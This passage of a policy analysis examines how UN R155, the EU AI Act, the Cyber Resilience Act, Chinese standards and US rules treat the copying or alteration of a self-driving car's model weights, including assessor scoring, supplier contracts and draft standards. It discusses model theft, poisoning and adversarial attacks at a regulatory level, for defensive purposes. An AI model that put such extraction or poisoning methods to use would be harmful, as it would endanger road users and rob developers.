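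In the first part, the entry for a driving model could be as short as "theft of perception software: risk 1, accepted". The full TARA would probably stay with the manufacturer. An assessor would have to ask for it to find out whether the manufacturer counted its own losses, or assumed that nobody would take the computer out of the car. The assessor is entitled to ask, because the document checks must cover the design information behind the risk assessment.

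Both parts must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. But R155's monitoring duties continue until the last car of that type is off the road. A manufacturer could therefore lawfully discard its record of the reasons for a rating while it still has to keep the rating current.

Italy's approval authority has published its method for these checks. In the July 2022 version, assessors have at most three days to read a vehicle's documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for tests. A team of two is enough if one member is qualified for two of the three roles. The cybersecurity expert needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture (or an equivalent), five years in a technical service, and at least 40 hours of training on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The method requires no qualification in machine learning, although outside experts normally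 help with the tests.

The Italian assessors give each requirement 2, 1 or 0 points. A vehicle needs an average of at least 1.7, with no zeros. If a share q of the requirements score 1 and the rest score 2, the average is:

2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

The vehicle therefore passes if no requirement scores 0 and no more than 30% score 1. An assessor who found the analysis of model theft weak could give the risk assessment 1 point, and the vehicle could still pass. Many assessors would probably consider a 0 too drastic for one doubtful entry in a long list, because it would fail the vehicle.

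The Italian method does give assessors a good reason to ask about the weights. When they audit a manufacturer's CSMS, they should fail the risk assessment process if the list of assets is incomplete or out of date. The list has to include every asset "relevant to the secure operation" of the vehicles. A driving model's weights belong on it because altered weights could cause a crash. Once the weights are listed, the assessor can easily ask about copying as well as alteration.

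### How a low rating avoids a test

When the authority or technical service tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, it mainly samples the risks that the manufacturer rated high.

Suppose a manufacturer lists 40 risks and rates 10 of them high. The technical service has time for 10 tests, and picks eight at random from the high risks and two from the other 30. Each high risk then has an 80% chance of being tested, and each of the others has about a 7% chance. Real assessors don't choose at random, and one who knew about model theft could choose to test it. But testing a theft with a risk value of 1 would leave less time to test attacks that could kill someone.

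Even if the assessor chooses to test the protection of the model's weights, the test may be easy to pass, because it checks only the measures that the manufacturer documented. For example, if the documents say that ordinary users cannot open the weights file, the tester can log in as an ordinary user, fail to open the file, and record a pass without trying to remove the storage chip and read the weights from it. In Italy, the technical service repeats tests that the manufacturer has already done, so if the manufacturer never tried to extract the weights, the service has no such test to repeat.

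Two days of testing is enough to find an open debug port or an unencrypted file, but far too short to show whether a team of specialists could extract the decryption key in four months. An authority would have to rely on longer tests by the manufacturer or an independent laboratory to judge that, and R155 doesn't specify how long they should last.

### After approval

The authority must verify the manufacturer's yearly report and, if a protection no longer works, require the manufacturer to fix it. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate and then reconsider the vehicle approvals that depend on it. Italy also audits certified manufacturers at least once every twelve months.

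This system is better at detecting tampering than copying. An altered car may still send data to the manufacturer or be taken to a garage, where somebody might notice the change. Copying the model on a workbench leaves no such trace, so the manufacturer could honestly report no attacks in a year when someone had stolen its model.

Withdrawing the approval is also a poor remedy for theft. It can stop the manufacturer from selling more cars of that type, but the thief still has the driving model. An authority that had accepted a "negligible" rating would struggle to justify such a severe penalty. It would more likely ask the manufacturer to redo the rating and encrypt the next version with a new key.

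That may not be enough if the flaw is in a chip's permanent start-up code, as on the Tegra X2, because a thief might extract the new key the same way. R155 requires manufacturers to have processes for mitigating such threats "within a reasonable timeframe". It's hard to say what timeframe is reasonable for a flaw that no update can repair.

### What outsiders can see

A buyer can look for the approval mark, which must be on or near the car's data plate. UNECE's example has E4 in a circle, for the Netherlands, followed by 155R-001234. The first two digits of the approval number, 00, show that the authority approved the vehicle under the original version of R155. The mark does not show how the manufacturer rated or protected a driving model.

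Authorities upload each approval and its supporting documents to DETA, a secure UN database. According to GlobalAutoRegs, DETA holds about 153,300 approvals, and only the authorities, 20 manufacturers and four technical services have access. An authority in another country can study an approval in DETA and dispute it. This is the closest R155 comes to outside scrutiny, but the second authority sees only what the first one uploaded.

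Manufacturers have a good reason to keep a full risk assessment secret, because an attacker could learn from it where the keys are and which attack risks the manufacturer decided to accept. But this is a weak argument against publishing a single sentence about whether the weights are encrypted, since anyone who can read the storage chip can already find that out.

### When a supplier owns the model

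A carmaker that buys its perception network from a supplier, already installed on a driving computer, still holds the R155 approval and answers to the authority. It must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers, identify the risks they create, and collect and verify information from the supply chain. The duty to manage dependence also covers the manufacturer's own "sub-organizations", so a carmaker can't avoid it by moving its AI team into a subsidiary.

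A supplier may not want to explain its protections to a manufacturer that is developing its own model. R155 seems to let the supplier show them to the assessor instead. Where the information is a supplier's know-how, the manufacturer "or their suppliers" must provide enough of it for the checks, and the authority must keep it confidential. This could satisfy the authority, but the manufacturer would be vouching for protections it had never examined.

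Under ISO/SAE 21434, customer and supplier record who does what in a cybersecurity interface agreement. VDA, the German car industry association, whose members include both carmakers and suppliers, provides a template for this agreement in *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021). For each document the standard requires, the template shows who is responsible for it, who approves it, who helps and who only needs to be informed.

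The carmaker is responsible for the vehicle's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The supplier checks it against an "out-of-context" TARA, a generic analysis of its own product that does not assume a particular car. For most documents, the template recommends "short as deliverable and full at location", meaning that the supplier hands over a summary and keeps the full version on its own premises. The carmaker then gives the authority the outcome of its own analysis, so the assessor may be reading a summary that is itself based on the supplier's summaries.

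#### A closed package

The table shows a plausible division of the work if the supplier delivers the network as an encrypted package that the carmaker can install but not open. The rows on rating and monitoring follow VDA's template, and the others are inferences from R155 and from how driving computers work.

| Task | Supplier | Carmaker | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the risks | Checks the carmaker's TARA against its own generic one | Is responsible for the TARA of the car | The carmaker's rating leaves out the supplier's loss |
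| Protect the model | Signs and encrypts the package, and holds the keys | Enables secure boot and locks the debug ports | Each assumes that the other has closed a gap |
| Test the protections | Tests its own product | Tests the finished car | Nobody tries to extract the weights from a production car |
| Monitor attacks | Chooses sources to watch, and may hear about attacks on other customers' cars | Chooses sources to watch, and sees its own fleet's data | They disagree about what is serious enough to share |
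| Report to the authority | Tells the carmaker what the contract requires | Reports at least once a year | The supplier learns of an attack but has no duty to pass it on |

The two companies could rate the theft of the supplier's model very differently. The supplier knows what the model cost to train and might rate the theft a 5. The carmaker loses little if someone copies another company's software, so it might rate it a 1. The template should reveal this disagreement, because the supplier has to check the carmaker's analysis. But that check is meant to verify the carmaker's security goals, and the supplier might leave the carmaker's rating unchanged and protect its model as it sees fit.

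The supplier's self-interest may protect the weights better than R155 does, because a supplier that sells one model to several carmakers has a strong reason to encrypt it. But the supplier can't lock the debug ports in its customers' factories, so it should write that requirement into its agreement with each carmaker. The carmaker, in turn, worries about the network it receives, since a poisoned or badly protected one could make its cars crash and it can't inspect the network itself.

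A carmaker could give an independent laboratory a production computer and a few months to try to extract the model's weights. The carmaker would probably need the supplier's permission, because supply contracts may forbid reverse engineering. Accepting the supplier's word would be risky under Italy's method, under which the requirement for testing processes is unmet if "vendor claims are taken at face value".

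The agreement also has to last as long as the cars. A supplier could close down, or stop supporting a model after eight years, while the carmaker still has to monitor attacks on it. Without the source files or the signing keys, the carmaker might be unable to replace a compromised network. It could ask for a trusted third party to hold a copy, although that copy could also be stolen.

### What companies publish

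Companies mostly publish the fact that they have a certificate.

| Company | What it obtained | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Audi | Certification of its CSMS for the UNECE region (2021) | SNCH, Luxembourg's certification body |
| Foxtron, a Taiwanese maker of electric vehicles | ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089 certificates (2026) | DEKRA |
| Tensor Auto, a self-driving car company | ISO/SAE 21434 certificate (2026) | Applus+ IDIADA |
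| Samsung Display, a supplier of screens | ISO/SAE 21434 certificate and an industry label for vehicle cybersecurity (2026) | DQS |

Audi's *Automotive security & safety*, from 2025, is the most detailed of these statements. Audi runs one management system for cybersecurity and software updates, and took ISO/SAE 21434 into account when designing it. It develops cars with identifiable threats in mind, monitors them after production starts, and issues software updates if necessary. Technical services audit the system every year and recertify it every three years. Audi attributes the yearly audits to R155, although the regulation requires only a yearly report and lets the authority check more often.

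Audi's statement describes protecting "the vehicle and its onboard electronics" from unauthorised access, but it does not name driving models, their weights or any other specific software as a protected asset. This omission is very weak evidence about what Audi does, because a company would list its assets in the documents that R155 keeps confidential, not in a two-page public statement.

The other three certificates come from private certification rather than R155. Tu (2026), in *Foxtron clears another hurdle in the race to make SDVs globally compliant*, reports that Foxtron's two certificates cover cybersecurity engineering and software update engineering. Walford (2026), in *Connected Car News*, reports that Tensor's certificate covers its cybersecurity management system. According to DQS (2026), Samsung Display's assessments give customers independent evidence of its processes "within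 the assessed scope".

Italy does not require manufacturers seeking R155 approval to have certificates like these, but they must tell its auditors about any they hold. Such a certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a method for finding and treating risks. It doesn't show whether the company applied that method to a driving model or whether the model's weights are hard to copy.

The public knows more about Tesla's protection of its weights, but largely because Kühnapfel and colleagues attacked the computer and described what they found.

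### Auditing a company or testing a model

ISO/PAS 5112, published in 2022, is a guide to auditing a CSMS. Its planned successor is ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, which covers how to run an audit programme, what auditors need to know, and what evidence companies should provide. Companies throughout the supply chain can use it, so a carmaker could audit the supplier of its driving model the same way an authority audits the carmaker. ISO moved the draft to the approval stage in April 2026.

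The draft explicitly leaves out cybersecurity assessments, which judge whether a particular product is secure enough. An auditor following it might ask whether a supplier has a process for listing its assets and look at a few examples, but would not try to read the weights from the supplier's driving computer. A company could therefore pass a good audit with a poorly protected model if its processes were sound and it had followed them when it rated theft of the model as negligible.

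In a June 2026 presentation, Wallace Ruiz of DEKRA proposed evaluating the model itself under the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms (SESIP), a scheme for certifying the security of chips, software and other parts of connected devices. The evaluation would cover the weights, the code that prepares the network's inputs and interprets its outputs, the software that runs it, and the mechanisms for updating and retraining it. A laboratory could reuse existing certificates for parts such as secure boot or a trusted execution environment (TEE) and concentrate on the new parts.

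This would suit the closed package well, because the supplier could open it to a laboratory instead of to the carmaker. The carmaker would receive a certificate for a specific version of the product. An authority could accept that certificate as evidence under R155 but would not have to.

SESIP has five levels, and Wallace Ruiz suggests how tests with adversarial inputs could become harder as the level rises. At level 2, the laboratory would use random changes or publicly available tools. At level 3, it would use the best known attacks for the kind of system under test. Levels 4 and 5 would require formal or semi-formal arguments that the network is robust, which would be very difficult to make for a large driving model.

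The proposal is less developed on model theft. Its "AI Model Security" objective covers only tampering and unauthorised modification. A separate objective protects the confidentiality of sensitive data, and an evaluator could count the model's weights as such data. It would be better to name the weights explicitly, since otherwise a supplier might get a certificate for a model that is protected against alteration but not against copying.

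Besides the missing catalogue of attack methods, Wallace Ruiz identifies gaps in SESIP itself. The scheme would need new requirements for the security functions of AI products, and new rules for evaluating their development, retraining and dependence on other software. It might also need to handle updates differently, because a certificate applies to the configuration that the laboratory evaluated. If a supplier retrains its network every month and each evaluation takes three months, the supplier will have replaced the evaluated model before the certificate is issued.

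DEKRA is a testing company and would gain business from such a scheme, but the proposal would do more to check that weights are protected than anything R155 requires.

### Should a supplier get its own approval?

Another option would be to approve suppliers' products separately under R155. In April 2026 the UK presented a first concept for this to the UN's cybersecurity group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One part of the regulation would still cover vehicles, a second would cover components, and a third the installation of approved components in a vehicle that already has R155 approval. A component's manufacturer would need its own CSMS, risk assessment and reporting.

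A driving model might be better protected if its supplier held the approval. The organisation whose losses R155 counts would then more naturally include the supplier, and the supplier could no longer leave a carmaker to deal with the theft of the model when the carmaker would lose little from it.

The current version, however, would not cover driving computers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK narrowed the concept in August 2026 to components that connect only to a vehicle's power supply or read its data through an approved interface. A fleet-tracking device might qualify, but a computer that sends commands to the steering and brakes would not, even if sold as an add-on.

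CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, also wants to exclude any part that a vehicle needs for its original approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Component/STU type approval under UN R155*, CLEPA argues that a car's cybersecurity depends on how its systems interact, and that only the carmaker can see the whole design. This is a strong argument against approving a driving computer instead of the car, but a weaker one against approving both, because a carmaker that receives the computer as a closed package cannot see inside it.

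The proposal is still at an early stage. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group discussed it again on 3 September, and that on 20 November Japan's vehicle-testing laboratory was still asking which manufacturer would need a certificate for installing a component. The group plans to send a working document to GRVA in January 2027.

#### One authority for both checks

The proposal for a single authority has advanced much further. Germany told the UN group that splitting the work between two authorities had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). By May, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK had joined Germany in sponsoring a text that would require one authority to do all of it.

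Carmakers, suppliers and trailer makers opposed the proposal, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) summarises their objections. They said a company with vehicle approvals from three authorities would need three certificates for the same management system, and that it was unclear what would happen if someone challenged one of them. They suggested letting authorities agree to use each other's certificates and record the agreement in the approval documents. The cybersecurity group reached no consensus on 3 September, but GRVA adopted an amended version of the proposal later that month, ahead of the March 2027 vote.

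A single authority would be better placed to judge how a manufacturer rates the risk of model theft, though the industry's complaint about extra work is fair. The method for rating risks is part of the CSMS, while the rating for a particular car is part of the vehicle approval. An authority that sees only the vehicle documents might find a risk value of 1 for model theft and not realise that the manufacturer's method leaves out the company's own losses. An authority that has examined both can ask whether the method makes sense for a car whose most valuable part is its driving model.

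The rule would not require every company involved in a vehicle to use the same authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance that GRVA adopted at the same session allows a second manufacturer that converts an approved van to get its own certificate and approval from another authority. If the conversion adds a driving computer, that authority may assess how well the second manufacturer protects the driving model on it.

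## What do other laws on AI and automated driving add?

Apart from R155, no major law on AI or automated driving in the EU, China or the United States clearly requires a carmaker to keep a driving model secret. Several address alteration of the model, mostly in general terms. The EU's AI Act mentions attacks on the confidentiality of AI systems, but its security requirements will apply to cars only if the EU writes them into later vehicle rules.

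### The UN rules on fully automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without constant human supervision. It voted twice because the countries involved belong to two different agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The text becomes UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement, which is also the basis of R155. A matching text becomes Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. Each party to the 1998 agreement decides how much of the text to put into its own law.

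Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the parties on 30 July, which started the usual six-month period for objections. The parties probably won't block it, because the June vote was unanimous.

The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they will not apply to the driving models in most cars now on sale. Many of the first vehicles affected will probably be robotaxis. The Straits Times reports that China and the United States together had about 8,000 of them in 2025. A company that runs its own model in its own taxis faces less risk of an attack by the vehicle's owner. That risk will grow if manufacturers sell fully automated cars to the public.

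#### What they add on security

The new rules seem to rely mainly on R155 and R156 for cybersecurity. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security testing, the rules are consistent with both regulations and treat cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life.

A fully automated vehicle must store safety-related data about its driving, and the draft required that this data be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This protection covers copying or altering the recordings, but not the model. The draft also required that people be able to retrieve the data in a standard format through an electronic interface, so the manufacturer can't block all access to the recordings.

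A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also require manufacturers to file a report whenever they identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant ECU. The earlier wording covered ECUs that were already compromised. Under the new wording, a manufacturer would have to report a workable method of replacing a model's weights even if nobody had used it. It is less clear whether a method of copying the weights would have to be reported, because copying threatens the ECU's secrets without affecting how the car drives.

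The reporting would have to align with R155 "where this Regulation is applied". Countries such as the United States could adopt the automated-driving rules without R155. Manufacturers there might then report threats to a driving computer without having to follow R155's requirements for protecting it.

#### The safety case

The general safety requirements in the new rules may do more to protect the integrity of a driving model. A manufacturer must present a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict tests with pass marks.

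Much of the evidence that a driving model is safe will be test results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. If someone replaces the model's weights after testing, those results no longer apply to the model in the car. A convincing safety case should therefore explain how the manufacturer ensures that its cars run the model it tested, for example with secure boot and signed weights.

The safety case gives a manufacturer much less reason to keep the model secret. Theft of the model does not invalidate any test results, so it matters to the safety case only if the manufacturer considers that a thief could use the copy to design adversarial inputs.

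Simulation could even make theft easier, because a simulated test needs a working copy of the model, and each computer that runs the test is another place to steal it from. Sidley notes that authorities may examine the simulation tools and ask for demonstrations or further tests. The rules give them good reasons for this, but a manufacturer should keep track of who receives a copy of the model.

The security provisions may still change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's cybersecurity group had a review of them on its agenda for September 2026. It also reports that the group responsible for the automated-driving rules plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. A country that wanted explicit protection for model weights could propose it then.

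### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU laws. These include the laws on vehicle type approval, so a model that steers and brakes a car will normally be high-risk.

However, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to only some products under these laws, such as toys and lifts. Article 2(2) exempts cars from nearly all of these requirements. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules on AI safety components.

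The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) confirmed in February 2026 that the Act applies only indirectly to AI that is part of a vehicle's type approval, and that the EU had not yet adopted the more specific vehicle rules. The firm expects the Act's requirements to form a "basic or minimum standard" for those rules. That may be too strong, because the Commission could take a requirement into account and still decide that cars need something less strict, or that R155 is already sufficient.

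The EU's existing rules on approving fully automated vehicles would be an obvious place for new requirements. As the text on EUR-Lex shows, the Commission adopted these rules under Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, the main EU law on vehicle safety. The AI Act amends that article, among others.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, the Act would still apply to cars only indirectly.

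#### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, "confidentiality attacks" and flaws in the model.

This list matches the attacks on a driving model much more closely than Annex 5 of R155 does. If "confidentiality attacks" include imitation and the recovery of training data, the list covers all four machine-learning attacks that have no row in the annex. It would also give an assessor a reason to ask about copying even if the manufacturer had rated model theft as harmless.

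The wording of Article 15 is less clear about owners who alter the model in their own car. A manufacturer might argue that an owner is not a "third party". The better reading is probably that buying a car doesn't authorise anyone to rewrite its driving model, but the article does not settle the point.

For now, Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly when the driving model is part of a type-approved vehicle. If vehicle law adopted an equivalent rule, carmakers couldn't assume that their existing safety work would satisfy it. *Leveraging Existing Road-Vehicle Standards to Address EU AI Act Compliance* (Zafar, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared the Act's high-risk requirements with road-vehicle standards, including the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and found notable gaps as well as overlap.

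#### A draft standard that defines model theft

European standards bodies are preparing a standard, prEN 18282, to help companies meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, defines model weights and model theft. Model theft means copying a model or its parameters, or enough of them, through direct access or by sending the model inputs and observing its outputs. This definition covers both kinds of extraction, copying and imitation.

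The draft classifies model theft and two ways of recovering information about training data as confidentiality attacks. Its definition of *model poisoning* includes the deliberate manipulation of a model's parameters. That would cover rewriting the weights in a car, even though Article 15 itself refers to poisoned components "used in training".

The draft is also clearer than ISO/SAE 21434 about whose losses count. A note to the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk refers to harm to an organisation, so a manufacturer following the draft would find it hard to exclude its own loss from a stolen model.

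For each type of attack, CEN-CENELEC sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve it, and to limit its effects. Separate clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. An authority could borrow this structure when applying R155's duty to consider "any other relevant risk". Taylor Wessing notes that authorities and testing organisations already use standards as references when evaluating safety concepts.

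The draft has an important gap for cars. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and a note describes confidentiality attacks as exploiting a system's observable "outputs, responses, or interfaces". An owner who removes a storage chip and reads the weights commits model theft by direct access, but the defences against this, such as encrypted storage and locked debug ports, are conventional. A manufacturer would need to use the standard together with R155 or ISO/SAE 21434, and make sure that the teams applying them did not each assume the other was protecting the storage chip.

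The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The published standard would be voluntary. If the EU cites it in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. This presumption would have little direct value for a driving model in a type-approved car, because those requirements do not apply directly to such a model.

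### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Most of these requirements apply from December 2027. The Act excludes products covered by the General Safety Regulation, so it does not apply to ordinary cars, vans, lorries and buses.

The exclusion spares carmakers two overlapping sets of rules, but the Act is more explicit than R155 about stored data. It requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of that data, for example by encrypting it. A driving model's weights would be a good candidate for this protection. For now, the legal case for encrypting a robot lawnmower's navigation network may be clearer than the case for encrypting a car's driving model.

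Applying the Act to cars would not, however, address owners who install altered weights themselves. Its integrity requirement concerns changes that the user has not authorised, and in this case the owner is the user. That limit makes sense for a laptop, whose owner should be able to install other software, but much less for a car, where other people on the road bear part of the risk.

It is harder to tell whether the Act applies to a driver-assistance computer that someone buys separately and fits to a car, because the answer depends on whether the General Safety Regulation covers the device.

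### China's vehicle standards

China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement and has its own cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, which has been mandatory for new vehicle types since January 2026. Like R155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment. It also sets specific technical requirements and methods for testing them, which address the complaint China's expert made about R155 in 2022.

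| What the car stores | R155 | GB 44495-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic keys | Security controls, such as an HSM | Prevent unauthorised access to secret and private keys |
| Start-up code | General measures against unauthorised access and alteration | Protect the update system's start-up code and firmware, or stop it from starting normally after tampering |
| Safety-critical data | Access control for configuration parameters | Prevent unauthorised deletion or modification |
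| Personal data | Access control | Prevent unauthorised access to sensitive personal information |
| Proprietary software | Access control against extraction | No matching requirement |

The Chinese standard gives brake parameters and airbag thresholds as examples of critical data, and R155 gives similar examples of configuration parameters. An inspector could reasonably count a driving model's weights as critical data too, since changing them can make the car crash. But the standard requires critical data to be protected only against deletion and modification. For stored data, it specifically protects the secrecy of keys and sensitive personal information. A manufacturer that stored its weights unencrypted, with a signature to detect changes, might therefore pass every specific test.

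If the manufacturer encrypts the weights, the standard protects the key, which is useful because a tester can check whether the key is readable. But the standard leaves the decision to encrypt the weights to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

China's standard is easier to test against than R155, so two laboratories are more likely to reach the same verdict on a car's keys or start-up code. But its specific tests are most helpful for the items they cover, which do not clearly include a driving model's weights. R155 is broader on copying because row 19.1 covers proprietary software.

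#### The new standard for automated driving

China published a second mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 automation. Vehicles at both levels drive themselves under certain conditions, but only Level 3 requires a person ready to take over. The standard applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to the same source, China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions.

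The provisions GlobalAutoRegs summarises concern safe stopping, not the theft or alteration of software. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. It must also switch on its hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the system without restarting the car.

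These rules could limit the harm from tampering. A car that detects altered weights while driving could use the tested stopping manoeuvre, if that manoeuvre works without the altered network.

### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), none of which covers cybersecurity. Sidley explains that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A rule like R155, which asks for "proportionate" protection, would be a poor fit.

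Carmakers still have to recall vehicles with safety defects, and a security flaw can be one. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. A flaw that let attackers replace a driving model's weights could lead to a recall for the same reason, but one that only let them copy the weights probably would not, because copying them would not make the cars less safe.

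#### Federal guidance

NHTSA also publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance, last updated in 2022. Some of its advice fits a driving model better than R155 does. It recommends that a credential taken from one vehicle should not give access to others, which is the main argument against using one decryption key for a whole fleet. It also advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs and attempts to trigger false detections in machine-learning systems, neither of which R155's annex mentions.

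The 2016 version of the guidance also addressed extraction. It suggested encryption to stop people from recovering and analysing an ECU's firmware, and advised manufacturers to limit opportunities to obtain unencrypted firmware from updates. Both measures were meant to hinder attackers who study firmware to find vulnerabilities. The same reasoning applies to a driving model, even without counting the manufacturer's commercial loss.

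The United States supported the UN's automated-driving rules, but its support does not make them American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country votes first and then follows its own process. If it decides it can't adopt the rules, it tells WP.29 why. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly" won't write the UN text into its regulations, though it expects the text to influence regulators and companies. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

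#### The connected-vehicle rule

One binding American rule regulates who supplies the software in automated cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the import and sale of connected vehicles containing certain technology from companies with specified ties to China or Russia. The software restrictions begin with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. The software restrictions cover external communications and automated driving, but not driver assistance that a human must supervise.

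The government worries that a foreign power could use a supplier to spy on drivers or interfere with their cars. The rule therefore addresses a kind of tampering that signatures cannot stop, because a dishonest supplier can itself sign a sabotaged model. The rule cannot stop other suppliers from delivering poisoned training data or a badly protected network.

The rule does not require anyone to encrypt or sign a driving model. A carmaker can sell a car with an American model whose weights any owner can read, but may be unable to sell the same car with a Chinese model, however well the supplier has protected it.

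### Copying, altering or neither?

The entries below concern a driving model's weights, and several rest on inference because the texts do not name them.

| Law or standard | Copying | Altering | Force for carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN automated-driving rules | Not directly | Indirectly, through the safety case | Regulation No. 185 due in January 2027 where countries apply it; fully automated vehicles only |
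| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, if a confidentiality attack includes model theft | Yes | Only through later vehicle rules |
| prEN 18282 | Yes, it defines model theft | Yes, as model poisoning | None; a draft of a voluntary standard |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Arguably, as stored data | Yes, unless the user authorises the change | None for ordinary cars |
| GB 44495-2024 | Only through the risk assessment, or by protecting the key | Yes, if weights count as critical data | Mandatory in China for new types since January 2026 |
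| GB 44721:2026, provisions on safe stopping | No | Limits the harm but does not prevent it | Mandatory in China for new types from July 2027 |
| US safety-defect law | Probably not | Yes, if a flaw makes the car unsafe | Binding, usually after a problem appears |
| NHTSA guidance | Yes, in the 2016 advice on firmware | Yes | Voluntary |
| US connected-vehicle rule | No | Only by excluding certain suppliers | Binding, with software restrictions from model year 2027 |
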